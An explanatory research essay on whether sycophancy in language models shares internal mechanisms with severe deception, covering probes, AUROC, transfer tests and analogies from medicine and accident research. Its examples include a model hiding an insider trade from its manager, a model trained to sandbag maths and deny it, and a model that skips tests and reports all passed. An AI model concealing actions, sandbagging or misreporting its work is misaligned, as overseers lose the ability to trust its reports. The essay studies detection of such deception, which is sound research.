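# Shared internal mechanisms as evidence linking minor and severe dishonesty in AI models

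## Small lies, serious deception and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes mislead the people who use them. Usually the dishonesty is minor, such as going along with a user's factual mistake, but occasionally it is serious, such as hiding a forbidden action from the person the model reports to. Researchers can now inspect some of the computation behind an answer, so they can ask whether minor and serious dishonesty use the same internal mechanisms. If they do, the minor cases, which are common and easy to study, might help researchers detect or predict the serious ones, which are rare.

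One minor form of dishonesty is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user against the answer it gives to a neutral version of the question. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" if the user adds that it is surely Sydney. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured sycophancy in four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and found that the models frequently switched answers when given a statement in favour of a plausible wrong option.

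An often-used example of serious deception is a simulation that Scheurer and colleagues built around GPT-4. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model, playing an investment manager at a fictional firm, receives an insider tip, trades on it, and then keeps the tip out of its report to its own manager. The prompt does not directly tell it to lie.

### What makes dishonesty minor or severe

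The Sydney answer and the insider trade differ in their stakes, planning, concealment and how long the pretence has to last. A lie can rank high on one of these and low on another. A sycophantic answer about a drug can injure someone without any planning, while a bluff in a poker game takes some thought about the opponent but loses them only a few chips. A lie with low stakes can also have to last a long time. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English, do normally in any other language, and deny all this when asked. This is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability or denying an ability one has. Each wrong answer is trivial, but the model has to keep up the pretence in every conversation.

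Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading outputs by how far they serve a goal, by what they misrepresent (such as the world or the model's own confidence, abilities or aims) and by whether they work through fabrication, omission or misleading emphasis. The audience for any of these outputs may be users, evaluators or the training process. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model could write the same sentence because it lacks the facts, because it has them but defers to what the user seems to think, or because the false belief serves one of its aims, such as keeping the user engaged. *AI Deception* (2025) instead divides the field into misleading surface behaviour, distortion within the model's reasoning and manipulation of its surroundings, and allows that a single episode can involve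 several of these.

*Minor dishonesty* is a convenient label for low-stakes falsehoods with little planning, and *severe dishonesty* for deception that involves high stakes, planning or concealment. The labels don't mark points on a single scale. A search for shared mechanisms could therefore find that a small lie and a serious one overlap inside the model in one respect, for instance because both contradict information stored in the model, while what makes the serious lie dangerous depends on different mechanisms.

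### Lying, deceiving and believing

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. People can also try to deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading.

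Researchers who study AI models often define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying when it makes a statement that is false and that it believes to be false, though they note that the everyday meaning usually requires more. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *knowing falsehood* for a statement the model believes to be false when it makes it, whatever its reason. In *strategic deception*, the model misleads someone because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing in that situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the difference with a poker player and two animals. The poker player's bluff is strategic because the player makes it for what the opponent will conclude. A stick insect that fools predators by its shape is not being strategic,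 and neither is a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before.

Both knowing falsehood and strategic deception depend on what the model believes, which is hard to establish. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, it might now believe the sky is green, or it might have learned to give that answer by reflex, without representing it as false. Prompts create a similar problem. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief. But when Gemini played a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a security breach, it described its own posture and gaze in the reply, as a novelist would, and seems to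 have treated the exchange as fiction. The model in the insider-trading simulation may have done the same.

Researchers get by with substitutes for direct access to belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three grounds. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, as it does for the insider tip. The model may state the fact once they take away the pressure to say otherwise, as with Canberra. Or the model may have done well in a course of training that it could not have passed without absorbing the fact. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes the test of a neutral question stricter, by keeping only questions that a model gets right and still gets right after the experimenters swap the answer options. Some circularity remains, as Cooney and colleagues concede: to demonstrate a hidden belief is already to detect a lie, so the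 verified test cases can include only lies that someone is able to detect in at least one setting. (Whether many existing test cases contain real lies at all is in dispute.)

Even the Sydney answer may not be a lie. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the same false claim changed models' answers far more when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The false belief also influenced models by a similar amount whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, although a flatterer would be expected to answer differently in private. The researchers interpret this as models revising their answers in light of new information, which is generally useful, but giving too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. If they are right, much of what passes for minor dishonesty doesn't involve knowingly saying something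 false, and any mechanism it shares with serious deception may be one for taking advice.

The serious case has a similar problem. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It trades and conceals a quarter of the time without any deceptive mechanism. To look for evidence of more than chance, he reran parts of the trading scenario on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know. So the chance of misleading her was part of the cause, whereas her knowledge would not affect a coin flip. The effect depended heavily on wording, though, and shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen with negatively framed questions.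 The experiment also doesn't show where the tendency to conceal came from, which could have been the prompt or the training data.

### Why the serious cases resist counting

Sycophancy is easy to count. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models for it in 390 multi-turn conversation scenarios, and failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The sampling error on each rate is under five percentage points either way. Because the scenarios probe for sycophancy, the rates do not describe ordinary use, but they are high enough to compare models and to detect the effect of a change in the prompt.

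Examples of severe deception are harder to collect, because models rarely deceive spontaneously. To train their detectors, Hollinsworth and colleagues used deception games, instructions to lie, and long transcripts in which the assistant had already behaved badly.

A clean test record also can't rule out rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes three million clean trials, each elaborate enough to give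 the model something to hide.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a shift in the inputs, deliberate or not, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common after release. Scale alone can cause surprises, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events that never occurred during development will become prominent in deployment.

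*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting bad behaviour too rare to show up in a small test. The method estimates how likely each test query is to draw out the behaviour, tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the test set gets larger, and extrapolates, for example from a test of 1,000 queries to the worst query in 100,000. It uses milder cases of a behaviour to forecast extreme cases of the same behaviour. Using sycophancy to forecast the concealment of a forbidden trade would mean extrapolating from one behaviour to another. That requires some reason to believe the two are connected, and the obvious candidate is a shared internal mechanism.

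### What there is to see inside a model

*Interpretability* is the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to early work on neural networks, long before today's chatbots. It has only a few basic terms, which we can introduce with the Sydney question.

The model first cuts the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists layer by layer until it can predict the next word. The numbers that it computes along the way are its *activations*. In the simplified form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give, each layer does two additions:

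new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

*Attention heads* are small units that move information between positions in the text. One of them might carry "Sydney" from the user's remark to the place where the model is about to answer. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and researchers often think of it as a store of learned facts. It might hold a link between Australia and Canberra. Because the components' contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each one pushed the model towards one city or the other.

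Each list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for true statements lie consistently to one side of the points for false ones, the line along which they differ is a *direction* for truth. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models represent many concepts in this way. A *feature* is a pattern of activation to which people can give a meaning, such as "the user has stated a firm opinion". Single neurons seldom match such meanings, because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They don't specify the patterns in advance, and the labels are added after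 training. A *circuit* is a set of connected heads, features and other components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as getting from the user's remark to the answer "Sydney".

Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it, so researchers intervene to find out what causes an answer. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction. If the model goes back to "Canberra" when researchers switch off the head that carries "Sydney", that head was contributing to the wrong answer. *Steering* adds something, such as a multiple of the truth direction, to see whether the answer changes. Shapira and colleagues used a method similar to ablation. They identified a tiny set of weights (the fixed numbers that a model acquires in training) that supported sycophancy in open models, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and the models' other abilities stayed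 largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The overlap they found therefore linked sycophancy to a useful habit, not to dishonesty.

### How a probe scores an answer

Much of the evidence on lying comes from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The simplest is the linear probe. It takes the activations *a*₁, *a*₂, … at one layer and one token, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

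*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose there were only three activations and the probe had learned the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, with a constant of −1. If the activations behind "Sydney" are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.7, and the score is about 0.85. If those behind "Canberra" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is −0.58 and the score is about 0.36. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations. The weights define a direction, and the score depends on how far along it an answer's activations are.

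Researchers fit the weights using statements they know to be lies and others they know to be honest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a study in which Bürger and colleagues used this method to reach 94% accuracy on unambiguous lies and truths, with activations from a single layer of the small model Llama-3-8B and some extra processing. However, a probe will use anything that separates the lies from the honest statements in its training set. If every lie in that set follows a message from a pushy user, the probe may have learned to detect pushy users instead. Researchers therefore care about *transfer*, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of lie detects a kind it has not seen.

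An answer is flagged as a lie if its score is above a chosen threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds and equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

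An AUROC does not depend on how common lies are, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how they would perform in use. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is a severe lie, and a probe catches 70% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. That performance is close to a published result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at that false positive rate, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Among a million responses, the probe would flag 70 of the 100 severe lies and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses. Only 70 of its 10,069 flags, about 0.7%, would be correct.

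The probe is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read, since a flagged response is about seventy times as likely as a random one to be a severe lie. But it is nearly useless for estimating how many severe lies there are. That estimate requires subtracting the expected false alarms from the total number of flags, and if the false positive rate were actually 1.01% instead of 1%, there would be 100 extra flags, more than all the lies the probe had caught.

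## What a shared mechanism would and would not let us predict

The claim that minor and severe lies share a mechanism can mean several things, and most of them don't justify using minor lies, which are common, to make estimates about severe ones, which are rare.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers and also hides an insider trade from its manager in the trading simulation. Researchers could make at least five claims about what these lies have in common. Each claim in the table is stronger than the one above it and needs its own evidence.

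| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Decoding: the activations reveal both kinds of lie | One probe separates new minor lies from honest answers, and another does the same for severe lies |
| Shared direction: both kinds differ from honest answers along the same line | A probe trained only on minor lies also detects severe ones, and control tests rule out other things the lies have in common, such as a pushy user |
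| Shared components: the model uses the same heads or features to produce both | Ablating those components changes both kinds of lie, while ablating comparable components does not |
| Shared cause: the same thing upstream decides when each kind occurs | Changing that thing alone moves both rates |
| Forecast: the minor rate improves predictions of the severe rate | Predictions that use the minor rate beat predictions that leave it out, for models that played no part in fitting them |

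Both kinds of lie can be decodable from a model's activations without sharing a direction. In a model with only two activations, honest answers might sit at (0, 0), minor lies at (2, 0) and severe lies at (0, 2). A probe that uses only the first activation would detect every minor lie but give severe lies the same score as honest answers. A second probe that uses only the other activation would detect every severe lie.

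A shared direction may play no part in causing the model to lie. Both the Sydney answer and the denial of the insider tip contradict either earlier text or the model's stored knowledge. The activations might represent that contradiction after the model has computed its answer. A probe could then use this representation to detect both lies, even though ablating it would not prevent them.

Shared components are easy to find if the search includes very general ones. Every answer passes through the model's final layer, so ablating it would stop all output, including both minor and severe lies. Experimenters therefore check how an ablation affects honest answers. Even a component that matters only for lying might activate for unrelated reasons, such as flattery in one conversation and concealment in another.

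Even if minor and severe dishonesty share a cause, one may not predict the other. An eagerness to please the reader may drive both the Sydney answer and the trader's report. But if all the models on the market are about equally eager, the differences in their sycophancy must come from something else and may predict nothing about concealment. Developers can also suppress a habit without removing its cause. In one case described in a later section, a model update reduced sycophancy but the circuit remained.

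A forecast can also succeed without any shared components. Companies that neglect sycophancy may neglect concealment too, which would make the two rates correlate across companies. A forecast based on that correlation would fail for a company that reduced sycophancy without addressing concealment.

### A toy model of motive and machinery

The gap between shared components and a forecast is the one that matters most here, and a simple causal model makes it easier to see. Suppose that a lie requires two things. The model must have a motive, and it must have a working component that represents "this is false", which it uses to steer away from the truth. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which a motive for a minor lie arises, *s* the share in which a motive for a severe lie arises, and *f* the chance that the component works when the model needs it. If *f* doesn't depend on the motive,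 then:

minor lie rate = *f* × *m*

severe lie rate = *f* × *s*

The table gives the rates for three invented models in which the component is identical and always works, so *f* = 1. It also gives their rates after researchers weaken the component until it works only half the time.

| Model | Minor lies | Severe lies | Minor lies, component weakened | Severe lies, component weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
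| A | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| C | 3% | 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 1 in 200 |

Models A and B have the same machinery and tell severe lies at the same rate, but A tells ten times as many minor ones. Anyone who used the rate of minor lies as a warning sign would worry about A and overlook C, even though C is a hundred times as likely as A to tell a severe lie. Examining the component doesn't help, because all three models have it. It would be present whether a motive for severe lying arose once in a hundred conversations or once in a million, so we can't use its presence to infer which rate is more likely.

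The component does support a claim about intervention. Weakening it halves both minor and severe lies in every model, and removing it would eliminate both. A researcher could measure the proportional drop in minor lies, which are plentiful, and expect the same proportional drop in severe lies without knowing how common they are.

That inference has two weak points. A model might have a second way of producing severe lies, such as working out a cover story step by step in writing, that would still work without the component. Removing the representation "this is false" might also turn some lies into mistakes. The model would still answer "Sydney" but would no longer represent the answer as false, so it would lie less often while misleading users as often as before. Experimenters therefore need to count misleading answers as well as lies.

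Minor lies can predict severe ones in this toy world, but only if something varies from model to model in the right way. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log(minor rate) = log *f* + log *m*

log(severe rate) = log *f* + log *s*

If *f* varies independently of the motives, the covariance of the two logged rates across models, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is:

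Cov(log minor rate, log severe rate) = Var(log *f*) + Cov(log *m*, log *s*)

The first term on the right is the variation in the shared component across models. If the component is well developed in some models and barely present in others, models that tell more minor lies will also tend to tell more severe ones. If the component is the same in every model, this term is zero and any predictive link has to come from the motives. The more uniform the shared mechanism is across models, the less it helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

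### How far an overlap should move our beliefs

Researchers don't know whether the motives for minor and severe lies are linked, and they might treat an overlap in components as a clue. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that clue. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.30 that the two kinds of lie have a common cause, which sets how often each occurs, and otherwise assume that they share only components. Suppose also that an experiment would find overlapping components with probability 0.9 if there is a common cause, and 0.7 if there isn't. Finding an overlap would then raise the probability of a common cause from 0.30 to about 0.36. These numbers are invented, but the chance of finding an overlap should be high even without a common cause, since any lie about a known fact presumably requires the model to retrieve the fact and then say something else.

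If the experiment finds an overlap, the probability of a common cause becomes:

(0.9 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

The finding barely changes the probability because it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A dozen independent findings of the same kind would bring the probability just short of 0.90. But a dozen analyses of one model's attention heads would not be independent, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

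Failing to find an overlap would be stronger evidence against a common cause than finding one would be for it. The chance of finding no overlap is 0.1 under a common cause and 0.3 under shared components, so that result would lower the probability of a common cause from 0.30 to about 0.13. If we also allowed for the possibility that the two kinds of lie share nothing, finding an overlap would be somewhat more informative, mainly because it would make that possibility less likely.

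An experiment that changed the supposed common cause would be a better test of whether it exists. Researchers could train a model to care less about pleasing the reader, check that the component for "this is false" still works as before, and then rerun the trading simulation. Suppose concealment would fall with probability 0.8 if there is a common cause and with probability 0.1 if there isn't. A fall would then raise the probability of a common cause from 0.30 to 0.77, and no fall would lower it to 0.09. The check on the component is essential because, if the training had damaged it, both kinds of lie would become rarer whether or not they had a common cause.

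### Stand-in measurements in medicine

Medical researchers often have to judge a treatment before the outcome they care about has occurred in enough patients, so they may measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, explains that the main attraction is to replace a rare or distant outcome with a more frequent or earlier one, which allows a smaller or shorter trial. Measuring sycophancy in place of serious deception has much the same appeal.

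Earlier writers had asked for a good correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome, preferably with a biological rationale. Prentice asked for more. Under his definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two working criteria, which he wrote in terms of rates over time. In a simpler notation, with *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *X* for the treatment, they are:

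P(*T* | *S*, *X*) = P(*T* | *S*)

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

The equation means that once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us further predict their risk of the true outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to show up in the surrogate. The inequality means that the surrogate must carry some information about the outcome.

Prentice's main example shows how hard the equation is to satisfy. Trials of breast cancer screening take years to show an effect on deaths, so researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out carried almost no risk of death, but also narrow enough that a woman with that diagnosis had the same risk of death whether or not she had been screened.

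For language models, the treatment is a change in training, the surrogate is the rate of minor lies, and the outcome is severe lies. If a developer turned model A into model B, minor lies would fall from 30% to 3% while severe lies stayed at 1 in 10,000. This violates the inequality, because the minor rate carries no information about the severe one. Models B and C violate the equation, because both tell minor lies 3% of the time but their severe rates differ a hundredfold depending on how the developer trained them.

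A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Prentice notes that blood pressure readings might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which affect the heart differently. Similarly, a sycophancy test might correctly rank several training methods if they all reduce a model's tendency to please users, yet mislead us about a method that only teaches the model to keep its answer when a user insists on the wrong capital city.

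Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet his criteria. He pointed to a large trial in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) observe that the criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes. Verification needs data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, but people usually want a surrogate because data on the true outcome are scarce.

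The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a surrogate can fail. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death, so it seemed plausible that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs, and the beats subsided in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned these responders to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

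Over an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo died, and the investigators stopped giving the two drugs. In the final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. The extra beats were a real warning sign and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

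This is a reason to doubt careless claims about interventions as well as careless forecasts. The toy model assumed that weakening a component has no side effects, but real interventions do have them, such as the resistance to correction that Shapira and colleagues caused by suppressing sycophancy. A model that resists correction might maintain a cover story more persistently. To learn whether an intervention reduces severe deception, researchers need to test it on cases of severe deception, even if they have to create those cases themselves.

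### Near misses and disasters

Accident researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether small mishaps can help predict large ones. Drawing on his experience in insurance, H. W. Heinrich claimed in 1931 that accidents causing major injury, minor injury and no injury have the same causes. He also proposed a ratio of 1 major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The claim about causes is known as the *common cause hypothesis*, and it is the usual justification for asking staff to report near misses.

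Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at a British railway company. She sorted them into incidents that killed or injured someone, incidents that caused damage, and near misses. She coded the causes of each incident using 21 factors, such as fatigue, maintenance and staffing, and compared each factor's share of the causes across the three levels of severity. The shares of only three factors differed significantly. Errors of knowledge made up 10.2% of the causes in incidents with deaths or injuries and 2.3% in near misses. The shares were 7.7% and 0.7% for training, and 16.6% and 6.9% for procedures. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis.

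Most of Wright's near misses came from drivers who volunteered reports and whom she interviewed, while the company's managers had investigated the serious incidents. She suspected that managers were quicker to blame training and procedures, so some of the differences may reflect who did the investigating. She could also have missed real differences because there were far fewer serious incidents than near misses. Studies of lying could have similar problems. If researchers draw minor lies from short quiz questions and severe lies from long simulations, the difference in format could hide a shared mechanism. A similar writing style in both data sets could also make separate mechanisms look shared. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, later found matching causes for accidents and near misses in data on Dutch trains that had passed a signal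 at danger.

Wright argues that even if the causes match, we cannot infer from this how often each outcome occurs. Her example is a level crossing. The number of collisions depends on how often trains and vehicles meet there and how often something then goes wrong, such as a driver trying to beat the train. The severity of a collision depends on other things, such as the train's speed and weight and the number of passengers. Similarly, a train driver may run a red signal for the same reason at two places, but at one of them the track layout makes a collision impossible. In the same way, a language model's habit of covering up mistakes would do little harm in a conversation about geography but a great deal when the model manages someone's money.

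Critics of the hypothesis had often relied on such frequencies. Heinrich's later co-authors pointed out that, in American national figures, accident frequency fell by 80% over forty years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. They took the gap as a sign that reducing minor accidents had only partly reduced serious ones. Wright read the same figures as evidence that the two are related, since both fell steeply. But safer machinery and better medicine could have lowered both rates over that period, even if neither rate predicts the other.

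Chemical plants are a clearer case of failure. Wright describes a 1993 study by Tinline and Wright which found that leaks of hazardous material had little or no correlation with injuries that kept employees off work, either within or between companies. In unpublished work, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all injuries of this kind at a Dutch plant happened during activities such as walking around and using the stairs. A plant could therefore prevent these injuries without preventing explosions. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that industries which judge their safety by the absence of minor incidents are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

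Hale kept the hypothesis but narrowed it. He suggested that a near miss is likely to share causes with a disaster only if it began with the same kind of sequence and would have become one had something not interrupted it. For example, a valve that sticks during a routine test is the kind of fault that can lead to a leak, unlike a fall on the stairs.

His suggestion offers a way to choose which minor lies to study. Flattery about a poem is probably the equivalent of a fall on the stairs. A model that skips one of the code tests it was asked to run, then reports that all of them passed, has disobeyed an instruction and hidden that from the person it works for. With more at stake, the same sequence would be severe deception. If any minor lies can predict whether a model would conceal a forbidden trade, lies like this one are better candidates than false answers about capital cities, although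 they are also less common and harder to verify.

### Where mechanistic evidence helps most

Despite these failures, there is a good argument for studying mechanisms. A correlation between minor and severe lies among existing models may not hold for a new model trained differently. If researchers knew why the correlation held, they could check whether the reason still applied to the new model. Prentice, though pessimistic, wrote that data alone would rarely establish that his criteria were met and that "biological or mechanistic considerations would typically also be necessary". He also allowed that a well-supported theory might justify using a surrogate for treatments related to those in which it had been tested.

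There is some evidence that knowing a language model's internal mechanisms helps predict its behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal state to predict whether its answers would be correct in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their two methods checks whether the model has formed the variables it needs for a task, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both did well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that ignored which features play a causal role. Because the study tested predictions of whether individual answers were correct, not how often a model deceives, it supports using causal features in a lie detector more directly than using them to forecast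 rates of deception.

For rare deception, a shared mechanism would be most valuable for setting an upper limit on the rate. In the toy model the severe rate is *f* × *s*, which can't be larger than *f*, however often the motive arises. Suppose researchers disable the component and ask the model 300,000 short questions on which it previously lied. If it tells no lies, then by the rule of three *f* is below about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and so is the rate of severe lies that depend on the component. Reaching the same limit directly would take 300,000 elaborate simulations. The short questions can't rule out severe lies that don't depend on the component, so the limit on severe lies overall is only as reliable as the separate evidence against that possibility.

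A mechanism could also help researchers build up an estimate in stages. By the rules of probability, the rate of severe lies is:

P(occasion) × P(motive | occasion) × P(lie | motive, occasion)

Suppose a model has something serious to hide in 1 conversation out of 1,000, has a motive to hide it in 5% of those conversations, and then lies 40% of the time. It would tell 1 severe lie per 50,000 conversations. Someone would have to check about two million ordinary conversations to see forty such lies, but could expect the same number from 2,000 staged conversations in which the model has something serious to hide.

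The estimate is valid only if staged occasions trigger the same process as real ones, and counting lies in the staged ones can't establish that. Gemini, for example, seems to have treated its conversation with the President as fiction. If researchers could identify the motive in a model's activations, they could compare staged occasions with the few recorded real ones and discard any simulation that the model treated as fiction.

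## Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on strategic deception

If minor and severe lies differ from honest answers along the same direction, a probe trained only on minor lies should also detect severe ones. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, partly because they have few examples of severe deception to train on. In some experiments, a probe trained on simple lies detected strategic deception almost perfectly, but in others it scored the deceptive answers as more honest than the honest ones.

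### How a transfer test works

The researchers record a model's activations on simple examples of honest and dishonest text and train a probe to tell them apart. They then apply the probe, without retraining it, to a scenario that involves strategic deception. The probe can succeed there only if something it learned from the simple lies also distinguishes the strategic ones.

One common contrast uses different instructions. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same statement as its reply in both cases. They cut the statement off early, at "The blue whale is the", so that the activations can't reflect whether it will be true or false. Only the instruction differs, so the probe must learn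 to detect whatever the instruction changes inside the model. The other common contrast uses roleplay. The model plays a character who has a chance to lie, and a second model sorts its replies into honest and deceptive ones.

Many of the tests use datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In two of these datasets, the model plays the insider trader. One covers its report to the manager, and the other its answer when someone asks directly whether it used inside information. Another dataset covers sandbagging, but the prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks and normally on others, so a model that sandbags is following instructions.

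The first prominent success was a 2025 probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained on instructed contrasts, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues corrected the probe's threshold, which cut its detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROCs, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives as 0.96 to 0.999, so on that model the probe ranked strategic deception above honesty almost every time.

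### From roleplay to insider trading

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested transfer on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on 231 roleplay responses, 172 of them deceptive, using activations from a layer about halfway through the model. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the trader answered a direct question about inside information, 0.706 for the trader's report, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

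The probe may have learned the wrong thing from the roleplay data, so its failure on sandbagging doesn't show that sandbagging has little in common with a roleplay lie inside the model. Suppose the probe's score is the sum of one number that measures whether the answer contradicts what the model knows and another that measures how sure the answer sounds. The table gives invented values for both.

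| Response | Contradicts knowledge | Sounds sure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay, honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roleplay, lie | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sandbagging, honest | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sandbagging, lie | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the roleplay data, the lies sound confident, so the second quantity helps the probe detect them. In the sandbagging data, the correct answers sound confident, so the probe scores honest responses higher than deceptive ones. Without the second quantity, the same probe would separate lies from honest answers in both datasets.

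Yoo and Skapars looked for real quantities of this kind with *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100 components of the roleplay activations. When they trained new probes on the insider-trading and sandbagging data using only those components, the AUROCs rose to between 0.869 and 0.950. These components therefore contained the information needed to detect each deception, but the roleplay probe had not used it well.

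They then searched for a subset of components on which a roleplay probe would transfer. Starting with none, they trained a probe on the roleplay data with each candidate component added, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the target data, such as the trader's reports. They repeated this until no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001. The final subsets had an average of 8 components for the direct question, 14 for sandbagging and 15 for the report. With these subsets, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained on the target data.

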